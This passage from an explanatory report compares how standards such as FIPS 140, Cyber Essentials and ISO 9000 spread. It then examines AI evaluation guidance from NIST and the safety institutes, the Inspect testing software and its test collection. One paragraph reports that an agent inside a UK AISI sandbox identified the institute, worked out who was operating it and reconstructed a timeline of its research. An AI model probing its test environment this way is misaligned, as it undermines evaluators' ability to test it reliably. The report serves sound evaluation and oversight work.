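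In its 2025 policy, FedRAMP generally prefers the patch unless other measures already block the attack, because a known vulnerability can create more risk than validation removes. Providers that use the patch must keep evidence that they submitted major new versions for validation within six months of release. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) treats a validated module and its stream of updates as equally acceptable, even for services that must use one or the other. If an update adds an encryption algorithm that no laboratory has checked, the new algorithm does not qualify.

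Under the 2025 policy, FedRAMP should avoid pushing providers and agencies towards software with known vulnerabilities. An agency could follow the validation rule perfectly and be less secure as a result, which is a concrete case of means–ends decoupling. Safety institutes would face the same problem if a buyer accepted only the tested version of an AI model and the developer then fixed a dangerous weakness in a later version.

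### A famous framework that few agencies measured

NIST wrote its Cybersecurity Framework in response to an executive order in early 2013 and published it a year later as a voluntary outline of standards and good practice, according to Insurance Journal's *Most Critical Infrastructure Sectors Haven't Adopted NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2022). It was intended for operators of critical infrastructure, which the government divides into 16 sectors, and at first no purchasing rule required anyone to use it. In May 2017 another executive order required federal agencies to use the framework for their own systems, but it remained voluntary for private operators.

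It is hard to say how many of them use the framework. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found in 2018 that none of the federal agencies responsible for the sectors had measured its use, and none of the 16 industry councils had a measure either. Two years later, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that two of nine agencies, the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, had developed a method. Medill on the Hill's *GAO report not clear if U.S. infrastructure protected from cyber threats* (2020) adds that GAO did not examine the quality of their data. GAO reported that by 2022 the agencies had measured adoption in 3 of the 16 sectors and identified improvements in 2.

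Insurance Journal's headline goes further than GAO's finding, which was that most agencies didn't know whether their sectors had adopted the framework, not that the sectors hadn't adopted it.

The agencies had few ways to find out. They could not demand information from private operators and had to rely on surveys and whatever industry groups would share, according to Defense One's *Agencies Must Measure Cybersecurity Improvements, Report Says* (2022). Officials at the health department said that the pandemic and a rise in ransomware attacks had taken up their time. The framework's lack of a pass mark must have made the job harder too, since a firm that skimmed it once and a firm that rebuilt its security around it could both say in a survey that they use it.

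There is little evidence on the framework's results. GAO interviewed 12 organisations that had adopted it, across six sectors, and they reported varying degrees of improvement. The best figure comes from the Environmental Protection Agency, which found a 32% increase in the use of recommended security controls at 146 water utilities. This measures practice, so it is better evidence than a count of firms that say they use the framework, but it doesn't show whether the utilities suffered fewer successful attacks.

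NIST's Cybersecurity Framework may well have become a standard, and people often cite it as proof that a voluntary government document can. But eight years after NIST published it, the agencies best placed to know could not show that it had, and they knew even less about why firms had adopted it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the same kind of document, and a survey of its users will leave the same questions unanswered unless it asks what they changed when they adopted it.

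### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, requires much less of an organisation, and its uptake is much easier to count. The government designed its five technical controls, including firewalls, malware protection and prompt security updates, to stop the most common internet attacks. Organisations can assess themselves for the basic certificate, while the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, includes an independent test of the same controls. According to the IT firm Knowall's *What do UK businesses actually get out of Cyber Essentials?*, the certificate is mandatory for government contracts that involve personal data. Smaller certified firms can also get £25,000 of free cyber insurance.

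The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* reports that certifiers issued fewer than 500 Cyber Essentials certificates in January 2017 and just under 3,500 in January 2023. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports that they issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025, 19% more than the year before. The annual figure is more useful than Knowall's total of nearly 190,000 certificates since the scheme began, because organisations have to renew every year and the total counts them again each time.

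Some of this growth came through private buyers. The wealth manager St James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms, and six of the country's leading banks and building societies joined the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in a statement promoting the certificate in supply chains. When large customers ask for the certificate, small suppliers may need it even if they never sell to the government. Network and coercion theories both predict this spread beyond the original buyer.

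The government also tried to find out whether the scheme works, which sets it apart from the other security programmes. Its impact evaluation of October 2024 relied partly on a survey of users. *Government's Cyber Essentials survey* (2025), a summary by the accountancy firm PKF Francis Clark, reports that 85% of users had become more aware of cyber security and that 88% of certified organisations felt better equipped to manage the risks. Both figures are based on the opinions of people who had paid for the certificate.

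Certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance. That figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate, as the NCSC acknowledges. It doesn't prove that the scheme helps, although the UK cyber security minister Feryal Clark said in an anniversary speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that the government could now "prove" it does. Organisations that apply are also likely to be more careful than others in ways unrelated to the five controls. This could account for part of the 92%, and a simple comparison of claims can't separate it from the effect of the controls.

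St James's Place provides somewhat better evidence because it compared the same network before and after the requirement. Incidents fell by around 80%, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*. This is only one company, and it may have made other improvements at the same time, but its partners had to take part and an outsider tested their controls. Several such cases, with similar firms for comparison, would make a good argument for the scheme.

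The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out that cyberattacks in Britain were at record highs when the minister declared success. That isn't strong evidence against the scheme either, because most British organisations have no certificate and attacks might have risen faster without the scheme.

### ISO 9000: following the buyers

ISO 9000 is the best-documented of these cases because researchers had certificate counts for many countries over several years. The International Organization for Standardization based it on BS 5750, a quality standard that the British Standards Institution published in 1979. Auditors issued the first ISO certificates in 1987. A certificate covers an organisation's processes, including how it controls design, purchasing and inspection, but not the quality of the finished product.

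*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) examines how ISO 9000 quality certification spread between countries. Certification took between nine months and more than two years and cost an average of about $187,000 in 1996, yet the number of certificates rose from 46,571 in September 1993 to 271,847 in December 1998. Britain's share fell from 60% to 22% as other countries caught up. Firms had mixed evidence that certification improved their work, so Guler and colleagues looked for other reasons why firms adopted it.

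Pressure from large customers is a likely reason ISO 9000 spread. The early push came from the energy, defence and telecommunications equipment industries, where the state was often the customer, the producer or both. The European Community then wrote ISO 9000 into its plans for the single market, and some of its directives required registration. In a 1991 survey in five European countries, more than half of the large firms required certified supplies. In the United States, the Defense Department, NASA and several other agencies decided in the mid-1990s to accept ISO certification from their suppliers.

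To test this explanation, Guler and colleagues compared 85 countries from 1993 to 1998, using 468 yearly observations. They asked whether the number of certificates grew faster when a country's government spent more, foreign companies had invested more, or its trading partners already had many certificates. They measured each influence a year earlier, to reduce the chance that certificates were causing the trade or investment, and controlled for lasting differences between countries.

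Their measure of influence through trade squares each partner's share of a country's trade and multiplies the result by that partner's number of certificates, so major trading partners count for far more than minor ones. A partner with 10,000 certificates and half of the country's trade adds 2,500 (0.5² × 10,000), while one with as many certificates but a tenth of the trade adds only 100.

The model relates logarithms, so its coefficients roughly describe percentage changes. A coefficient of 0.463 means that a 10% rise in government spending as a share of GDP, say from 20% to 22%, goes with about 4.5% more certificates (1.1^0.463 ≈ 1.045).

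| Influence on a country's certificates | Coefficient (standard error) | Change that goes with a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Government consumption, relative to GDP | 0.463 (0.200) | +4.5% |
| Foreign companies' investment, relative to GDP | 0.369 (0.070) | +3.6% |
| Certificates held by close trading partners | 0.722 (0.067) | +7.1% |
| Certificates held by countries that trade in the same goods | 0.146 (0.060) | +1.4% |
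| Technical publications per person | 0.017 (0.014) | +0.2%, could easily be zero |

The results for foreign investment and close trading partners are the most reliable. The estimate for government spending is imprecise and lost statistical significance under ordinary regression, which Guler and colleagues considered less suitable for these data. Government spending is also a rough proxy for buying power because it includes schools and hospitals. The weak result for technical publications is slight evidence against the idea that engineers spread the standard between countries as a professional norm, although two of the alternative methods did find an effect.

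Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, tested the supply-chain explanation with a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. According to this explanation, European companies sought certificates first and then asked their suppliers, including those abroad, to get them too, and the standard spread from these exporters to other firms in the same countries. Corbett checked four conditions that would all have to hold if this were true, and the survey answers were consistent with part of the spread having moved up supply chains in this way. Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett (2007), in *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000*, reached a compatible result using data on 56 countries over nine years, finding that the standard spread mainly between neighbours and trading partners.

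All this work explains who obtained certificates. Guler and colleagues note that they did not observe whether certified firms changed their practices, and that some may have adopted the standard only symbolically.

Even the certificate counts can't always be compared from year to year. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, the standard in the family that organisations now certify to, which is 76% more than the 837,978 reported a year earlier. But the Chinese certification body had reported nothing for 2023, according to Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, and China's 651,851 certificates in 2024 exceed the entire increase.

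### Buyers, inspectors and revisions

The clearest pattern is that a standard spreads when buyers can refuse products that don't meet it. FIPS 140 and ISO 9000 both had such buyers, and firms put up with long delays and high costs to satisfy them. The Common Criteria had one too, but the buyer's rule sent suppliers to laboratories without creating enough laboratories and reviewers to keep the list of approved products current. A government that made institute-style tests compulsory would need enough evaluators to meet the demand.

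Outside checking makes a certificate worth more, but it is slow and expensive. Cyber Essentials lets organisations choose whether to be independently tested, and only about a quarter of its certificates are for the tested level. The Cybersecurity Framework has no certificate, which made it cheap to adopt but left GAO with almost nothing to count. A voluntary AI testing guide that nobody checks would probably also be cheap to adopt, and its use would be hard to count.

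The checked standards also change slowly. FIPS 140-2 dates from 2001, and the US government approved its successor only in March 2019, according to the security company Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*. The International Organization for Standardization scheduled the new edition of ISO 9001 for September 2026, eleven years after the previous one, according to Brunato's *ISO 9001:2026 to be Published on September 16, 2026*. That pace may suit a quality manual, but AI developers release new models several times a year, so a process as slow as the Intel module's would often finish after the developer had replaced the model. Annual renewal, as in Cyber Essentials, would help but might still be too slow.

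### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An encryption algorithm has one correct output for a given key, message and settings, and NIST can check algorithms automatically. An AI model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, even if the product around it hasn't changed. A buyer would therefore learn less from even a complete description of the tested version than from a FIPS certificate.

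AI tests are also much less mature. FIPS 140 and Cyber Essentials check for particular features, such as an approved algorithm or a working firewall, that security engineers already had good reasons to want. Evaluators of AI are still working out which test results predict harm.

The markets also differ. ISO 9000 spread among hundreds of thousands of firms, most of which a customer could replace. Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, and a department that needs one may depend on its supplier as much as the supplier depends on the department. But developers have made voluntary agreements with institutes, so persuading a handful of companies to use a test may take no buying power. The ISO pattern seems more likely among the many firms that sell larger businesses products built on these models.

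These precedents are a biased sample, too. People still study them because they spread, or at least survived, and there is no good count of the government specifications that suppliers ignored, some of which had strong backing. In 1990 the US government began requiring its agencies to ask for a family of networking standards called OSI when they bought network equipment. Agencies and suppliers mostly kept using TCP/IP, the protocols of the internet, which already worked and had more users, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

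## The published guidance: what it asks for and how governments reuse it

OSI had the US government's backing but few users. Whether the institutes' guidance does better depends partly on how much work it involves and whether evaluators think that work is worthwhile. The most detailed example is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI released as a draft on 30 January 2026. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software gives to a model and scores without a person judging each answer. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It said the draft was mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI, and that better evaluations could also help buyers.

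NIST calls the practices preliminary and asked commenters which were already established and which were only emerging. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since, and the Network's joint guide still cited the draft in July.

### A purchaser's test from start to finish

The draft divides testing into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. To illustrate these stages, suppose a county housing office has to choose between Model A and Model B for an AI assistant that will help staff answer tenants' questions about housing support.

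The office should first write down why it is testing and what it wants to measure. "How often does the model give staff a correct and complete answer about local housing support?" is precise enough to test, whereas "Which model is better?" is too vague. The precise question also makes clear what the test will leave out, such as whether the model is rude to tenants.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its user wants to measure. Both suppliers might advertise their scores on a multiple-choice law exam, but the exam covers other areas of law, and housing officers' questions don't come with four possible answers. According to NIST, people often claim that a benchmark shows a broad ability, such as mathematical reasoning, when it measures something narrower. Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, recommend that test writers define the phenomenon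 and measure only that. If half of a test's questions require long sums, a low score may reflect bad arithmetic rather than ignorance of the rules, so the office should score the two abilities separately.

The office may find that nobody has published a test of its county's rules. The Network's joint guide, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers only the use of existing tests, so it won't help the office write a new one. Suppose the office instead finds 200 public questions from a neighbouring county with nearly the same rules.

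Public questions carry a risk of *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose Model A can answer 75% of questions it wasn't trained on and Model B can answer 78%. If 40 of the 200 questions were in Model A's training data and it gets all of those right, it scores 80% and outranks Model B. According to *Agents IA* (2026), from the French-language technology site DCOD, NIST recommends *canary strings*, unique sequences of characters that test writers put in their files. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the file, but failing to reproduce it doesn't rule out contamination, because the training data may have included a copy without the string. It is therefore safer to keep some questions private, as the Network also recommends. An assistant that can search the web during the test may also find the published answers.

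When the office runs the test, it has to decide what to hold constant, which is the problem of *comparability*. The Network treats marking answers separately from obtaining them. The same markers should mark both models' answers, using the same criteria. If another AI model does the marking, the office should check a sample of its marks against experienced staff's. But the same prompt may not be fair to both models. If Model B responds to the office's prompt by telling staff to consult a lawyer, its low score may show only that the prompt doesn't suit it.

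*Elicitation*, which NIST calls performance optimisation, would mean rewording the prompt and changing the settings until Model B performs as well as it can. How far to go depends on how the office will use the product. It should test tuned models if it has an engineer to tune the assistant, or the assistant as delivered if it will use it that way. It should also give both models similar resources. DCOD cites a cap of 500,000 weighted tokens (small units of text) on an agent's input and output, so that no system scores higher just by using more computing power.

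Evaluators can easily mislead themselves by tuning the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The office might divide its 200 questions into 4, 146 and 50.

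Fifty questions are too few for this decision. Suppose Model A gets 42 of them right (84%) and Model B gets 39 (78%). The margin of error on the six-point gap is about 15 points either way if the models' failures are unrelated, and about 11 points if the models tend to fail on the same questions (a correlation of 0.5). The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its *statistical power*. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true accuracies p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the office needs roughly

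n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. With true accuracies of 85% and 80%, that is about 900 questions, or about 450 if the failures overlap as above. The Network recommends doing this calculation where possible. It also says in a footnote that its percentages are only a rule of thumb. An office that copied the percentages and skipped the calculation could say truthfully that it had used the recommended split, and it would have learned very little about which model to buy.

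In the final stage, the office analyses and reports the results. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a practice-by-practice review by Princeton researchers, notes that NIST recommends stating the uncertainty, considering results for each question as well as the average, and qualifying any claims. NIST treats releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model did, as an emerging practice. The office could report that Model A did slightly better on these 50 questions with these prompts and that the gap could easily be due to chance, but not that Model A understands housing law better.

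A buyer who hires an outside evaluator could check much of this afterwards, because the Network tells evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the prompts and the settings. It would be much harder to check that nobody looked at the last 50 questions during tuning, or that the evaluator had a good reason for choosing this test.

### What a score says about other questions

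Even a well-run test leaves some ambiguity about what its score describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3 in February, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from *generalised accuracy*, its performance on all possible questions of the same kind. The housing office needs to know the generalised accuracy, because tenants won't ask exactly the 50 questions in its test.

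The two figures have different margins of error. Let B be the variance *between* questions, which comes from some questions being harder than others for the model. Let W be the variance *within* questions, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question on different runs. With n questions and m attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

- W ÷ (n × m) for benchmark accuracy
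- B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × m) for generalised accuracy.

More attempts at each question reduce only the part that comes from W, so the office needs more questions to reduce the part that comes from B.

Suppose the office gives two models its 50 questions ten times each, and both average 84%. One model gets the same 42 questions right every time and the remaining 8 wrong. The other has an 84% chance of getting each question right on each attempt.

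| | Always fails the same 8 questions | Fails any question 16% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between questions (B) | 0.134 | 0 |
| Variance within questions (W) | 0 | 0.134 |
| Standard error of benchmark accuracy | 0 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error of generalised accuracy | 5.2 points | 1.6 points |

The first model's benchmark accuracy is exactly 84%, and another hundred runs would not change it. But its accuracy on tenants' actual questions could easily be 75% or 93%, because the office has tested it on only 50 different questions. It may still be the better purchase, since staff can learn which questions it gets wrong and answer those themselves.

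Real models fall between these extremes, and Keller and colleagues estimate where they fall with a *generalised linear mixed model*. A simple version gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and relates them to the probability p of a correct answer:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with ability 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution, whose width shows how much difficulty varies between questions. Repeated attempts help separate this variation from the variation between runs. If a model fails one question nine times in ten and nearly always passes the others, that question is probably hard for it. If it fails every question about half the time, the cause is mostly run-to-run variation.

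Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (tests in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed model's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods but had narrower margins of error. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who looked only at benchmark accuracy would think that one model was better at such questions in general, which the data didn't show.

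The results for BIG-Bench Hard resemble the invented table. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their answers to each question were more consistent from run to run than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions, a difference the averages don't show.

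GPQA-Diamond's question writers also labelled their questions by difficulty, but the labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. An evaluator who chooses a test by its difficulty labels, without trying it on any models, may therefore choose one that is too easy or too hard.

The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty varies, although NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check them. More fundamentally, generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the housing office applied the method to the law exam, it would get a very good estimate of how the models do on law exams, but not of how they would do on the office's own work.

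### Objections to the draft

The Princeton researchers praised the draft's structure but thought it focused too much on accuracy. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, giving each model the same task five times. Agents often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next, or failed when the request was reworded. Most could not predict which tasks they would fail. An average accuracy score also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures.

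They asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective alongside capability. Evaluators would repeat every task, reword it, deliberately break parts of the environment, ask the agent how confident it was, and report how serious the failures were. They pointed out that 90% accuracy may be good enough for a tool whose work a person checks but far too low for one that acts alone. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, they found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely improved. They call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The models are also now at least a year old. But the objection to relying on averages would hold even if newer models were much more reliable.

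Eighteen civil-rights and civil-society groups made a different complaint in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA, the National Fair Housing Alliance, had used the draft to test whether AI models that recommend homes steer buyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure, and that a well-run evaluation can still miss the most important harms. The invented housing office measured whether its assistant's answers about the rules were correct, so it could follow every practice in the draft and never discover that the assistant suggests different neighbourhoods to Black and white tenants with the same income.

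The groups wanted NIST to recommend tests for *disparate treatment*, where a system responds differently to people who differ only in a legally protected characteristic, and for *disparate impact*, where its results are worse for a protected group. They also asked for monitoring after deployment, advice on what to do when a test finds harm, and stricter practices in fields such as housing, lending and employment. Some of their points came from practical experience, such as NFHA's trial, in which manual checks caught invented information and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA also worried that the test would break if a supplier withdrew the AI model that did the scoring.

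A general manual on measurement can't list the harms that matter in every field, so the draft's omissions are reasonable as long as people use it as a manual. They will matter much more if buyers come to treat the draft as the standard for a responsible purchase, because buyers will tend to leave out the same harms.

The Box Commons, a little-known group, asked NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to address certification, since evaluation results increasingly inform third-party credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. These letters show that some people expect the draft to matter, but they are weak evidence that it will, because people who expected it to have no effect had little reason to write.

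### From an American draft to a joint guide

The Network began to agree on common practices before NIST published the draft. CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST said in February that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should state their objectives in advance, make their work repeatable, check its quality, report each evaluation separately and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand. They also wanted evaluators to consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work less well in some of them.

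The joint guide followed in July. The Network acknowledges that the guide builds on existing documents, "most notably" the draft NIST AI 800-2, and took three principles for designing a test from that draft: comparability, external validity (whether results hold in real use) and cost control. The guide refers readers to the draft for more detail on almost every topic. Its sentence on why evaluators need a reason for testing is nearly identical to one in the February consensus. It gives Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples of suitable software, and cites a Singaporean starter kit for testing AI applications. On 24 July, the Australian Department of Industry published *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), which summarises the guide and links to the British page.

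The guide is narrower than the American draft, which covers agents and has a stage on analysing and reporting results. For agents, the Network refers evaluators to NIST's draft, an example protocol from METR and the Princeton research, among others. The guide also leaves out red-teaming (attempts to break a model's safeguards) and tests of a model's propensities (how it tends to behave), and it names no alternative guidance for either.

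Governments have since begun to fill some of these gaps. The Network's members plan further joint guidance, particularly on agents, according to the AI Security Institute. On 24 November, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), asking for comments on a draft about *human uplift*, another topic that the joint guide omits. Human uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than without it ("SI" stands for super intelligence). In July, individual institutes answered three of the open questions from February. Singapore's wrote about how to test whole systems, Canada's about which information evaluators should share, and France's about what to do first when money is short. The French institute recommends deciding which results would change the next step, then starting with quick tests. The Network has not adopted these answers, and its own guide still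 lists priorities for evaluators with few resources as an open question.

The later texts partly address the Princeton objections. In AI 800-3, published before the Princeton researchers' letter, Keller and colleagues showed how to separate consistent failures from random ones. The Network tells evaluators to run several attempts at each question and to consider worst-case results when assessing risk. But it presents repeated attempts as a way to reduce uncertainty within a budget, as NIST had, and the researchers had objected to that framing. It doesn't recommend rewording tasks to see whether the model still succeeds, or asking the model how confident it is.

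The civil-rights groups got less from the guide. The Network recommends reading transcripts and checking automatic marking against human judgement, which would catch some of the errors NFHA found by hand. But the guide doesn't cover testing for discrimination, and steering tenants by race would count as a propensity, which is outside its scope. When it mentions hiring, it advises evaluators to consider whether the business cares more about finding every strong candidate or filtering out weak ones, and doesn't mention discrimination law. The February point about languages and cultures didn't become a section of the guide either.

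NIST took a different approach in August with a draft called AI 200-2, or the TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a structured way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that an organisation begins with its objectives, then decides what to measure and how. A housing agency could use the framework to design a test for racial steering, but it would have to think of doing so itself. Buyers will also find it harder to compare suppliers if every agency designs its own evaluation, and making such comparisons easier was one of the main reasons for having common guidance.

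Shared wording is good evidence that the authors agree. Their agreement has some value because the ten governments have different interests, and NIST has said openly that it wants to promote American ones. The wording is weaker evidence that the advice is right, because the authors drew partly on their own work. Of the joint guide's 27 references, nine are publications by members' own governments and EU institutions, and seven more are papers co-written by Cozmin Ududec of UK AISI. This overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but it makes NIST's draft, the February consensus and the joint guide closer to three versions of one opinion than to independent opinions.

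Shared wording also doesn't show that anyone outside the institutes follows the advice. Australia's summary, for instance, doesn't require anyone to use the guide. A report from an independent evaluator would be better evidence if the evaluator cited the guide, described how it had divided its questions and let the buyer see its logs. Even that might not show that the guide had changed anything, because machine-learning researchers were keeping separate questions for their final tests long before any government advised it.

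## Records of use: the Inspect software and company safety documents

Software leaves clearer records of use than written guidance does. Inspect is UK AISI's free testing program, and outsiders can see how often people download it, how many programmers contribute to it, and which evaluators say they have switched to it. AI companies leave a different kind of record in their safety policies and in *system cards*, documents describing how they tested a new model.

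### How Inspect works

An Inspect evaluation has three main parts, according to UK AISI's online documentation, *Inspect*. The *dataset* is a table of questions or tasks, each with a correct answer or instructions for marking. The *solver* is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply, but others add prompts, hold a longer conversation or let the model work as an agent with tools. The *scorer* marks the final answer by comparing text or asking another AI model to judge it.

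The documentation gives an example based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it, and the correct answer is the pantry, since she put it there. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. A second model marks the result because the replies are in full sentences. An evaluator could remove the self-criticism step by changing one line of code, but this would make it a different test with the same questions.

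Agents also need a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where they can run code without affecting anything outside. Sandboxes can still leak information to the agent. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent inside one had identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Finally, Inspect saves a *log* of each run so someone else can read what the model did on every question.

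| Part | What Inspect supplies | What the evaluator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A common format | Which questions to ask |
| Solver | Ready-made steps and tools | The prompts, and how hard to work at elicitation |
| Scorer | Text matching or marking by a model | What counts as a correct answer |
| Sandbox | Isolation for the agent's code | What the agent can use and reach |
| Limits | A way to cap each run | How high to set the cap |
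| Log | A record in a common format | Whether anyone else may see it |

Inspect has no pass mark, and two companies can reach opposite conclusions with it. Suppose both run the same 100 hacking tasks on a model that has a 30% chance of solving any task on a single attempt. The first company allows one attempt per task and reports a score of about 30%. The second allows five independent attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so it reports about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If both have promised to hold back a model that scores above 50%, only the first releases it, even though both used the government's software and the same tasks.

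The computing budget matters in the same way. In mid-2026, UK AISI reported that raising the usual caps on agents' computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. In April 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, allowing up to 100 million tokens per run. The model completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who stopped at a tenth of that budget would probably have found the model less capable.

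### Counting the users

The pepy.tech statistics page *inspect-ai* lists about 115.5 million downloads of Inspect by September 2026, including 3.7 million in the latest 30 days. These figures include automated downloads. Many software teams have systems that reinstall every component whenever a programmer changes the code. A system that did so 100 times a day would download Inspect 3,000 times a month, so about 1,200 such systems could account for the whole monthly figure, and a single organisation may run dozens of them. Download figures can also undercount users, because an organisation can download the program once and share it with hundreds of staff.

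Download counts also vary too much to reflect the number of people using Inspect. pepy.tech's breakdown by version implies about 24 million downloads over the last quarter, or 8 million a month, more than twice the latest monthly figure. It is more likely that a few heavy automated users changed their set-up than that half of all evaluators stopped using Inspect.

The number of contributors is a better sign of use, because contributing takes some effort. UK AISI counted more than 240 in June 2026. But that figure includes anyone who corrected one small mistake, and it leaves out any company that runs thousands of tests without changing the program.

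The best evidence comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, because it had already built its own testing software and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo tried Inspect for three months and then decided to build all its new tests in it. Apollo expected to lose some control over design, wait longer for new features and perhaps spend weeks moving its old tests across. It switched partly because Inspect was good and its developers often answered difficult questions within hours. Apollo had also found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other software, and it hoped the field would converge on Inspect as the default way to share tests.

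Apollo's switch to Inspect very closely matches what Katz and Shapiro's theory predicts. Apollo wanted a program that others used, and it wrote that the benefits would grow if more evaluators joined. UK AISI's account of the switch is a little too flattering, though. UK AISI says that Apollo cited features that would have taken months to build, such as secure sandboxes, but Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to add such features.

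METR also depends on Inspect. A member of METR's technical staff calls it "absolutely central" to their evaluations, and METR has built a platform on top of it for running larger tests on remote computers. UK AISI says other government institutions use Inspect, but it doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check what they use it for.

Inspect is plausibly becoming a de facto standard among independent evaluators for building and sharing tests. Apollo and METR use it even though they could have kept using other software. But they use it to run their own tests, so its spread is weak evidence that evaluators agree on what to ask a model or which scores are worrying.

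### Keeping the tests working

UK AISI, Arcadia Impact in London and Canada's Vector Institute created *Inspect Evals*, a public collection of tests for Inspect that grew from more than 70 in mid-2025 to more than 200 by June 2026. UK AISI paid for the first eight months of maintenance by Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, which they describe in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025).

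Volunteers did much of the work, in groups of five to ten engineers who spent five weeks at a time converting tests from research papers. Each group had a project manager, and the engineers checked each other's work in pairs. They then ran leading models on the converted test and compared the results with the original scores. If the two differed by more than 5%, the engineers had to find out why. Such differences were fairly common because papers tend to leave out settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers.

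Volunteers ran the full test if they could afford to. Otherwise they used a random sample that cost no more than $100 or covered 10–20% of the questions. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that sampling adds noise, and a quick calculation suggests it adds a lot. Suppose a test has 200 questions, the original score was 80%, and a volunteer checks 40 questions. A perfectly faithful copy would miss the original score by more than five points about three times in ten, while a faulty copy with a true score of 72% would land within five points nearly four times in ten.

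Maintainers also had to repeat the manual checks whenever somebody updated a test. At $100 per test, one round of checks on 200 tests would cost $20,000 per model, which a government can easily afford. Finding skilled people with time to do this work is probably harder, and without maintenance even a widely used framework will slowly fill up with broken tests.

Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in a popular version of a test could spread through the field, and that a central collection might lead evaluators to overlook abilities it doesn't cover. They also compared models without special elicitation. This keeps the comparison consistent, but they note that it can favour whichever model suits the standard prompt. The Network's joint guide recommends elicitation, so someone who runs the ready-made tests as they are may be using an institute's software without following the institutes'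 advice.

### What the companies promise

The largest AI companies have adopted *frontier safety policies*, in which a company names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and says how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. METR, not a safety institute, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September, two months before UK AISI existed.

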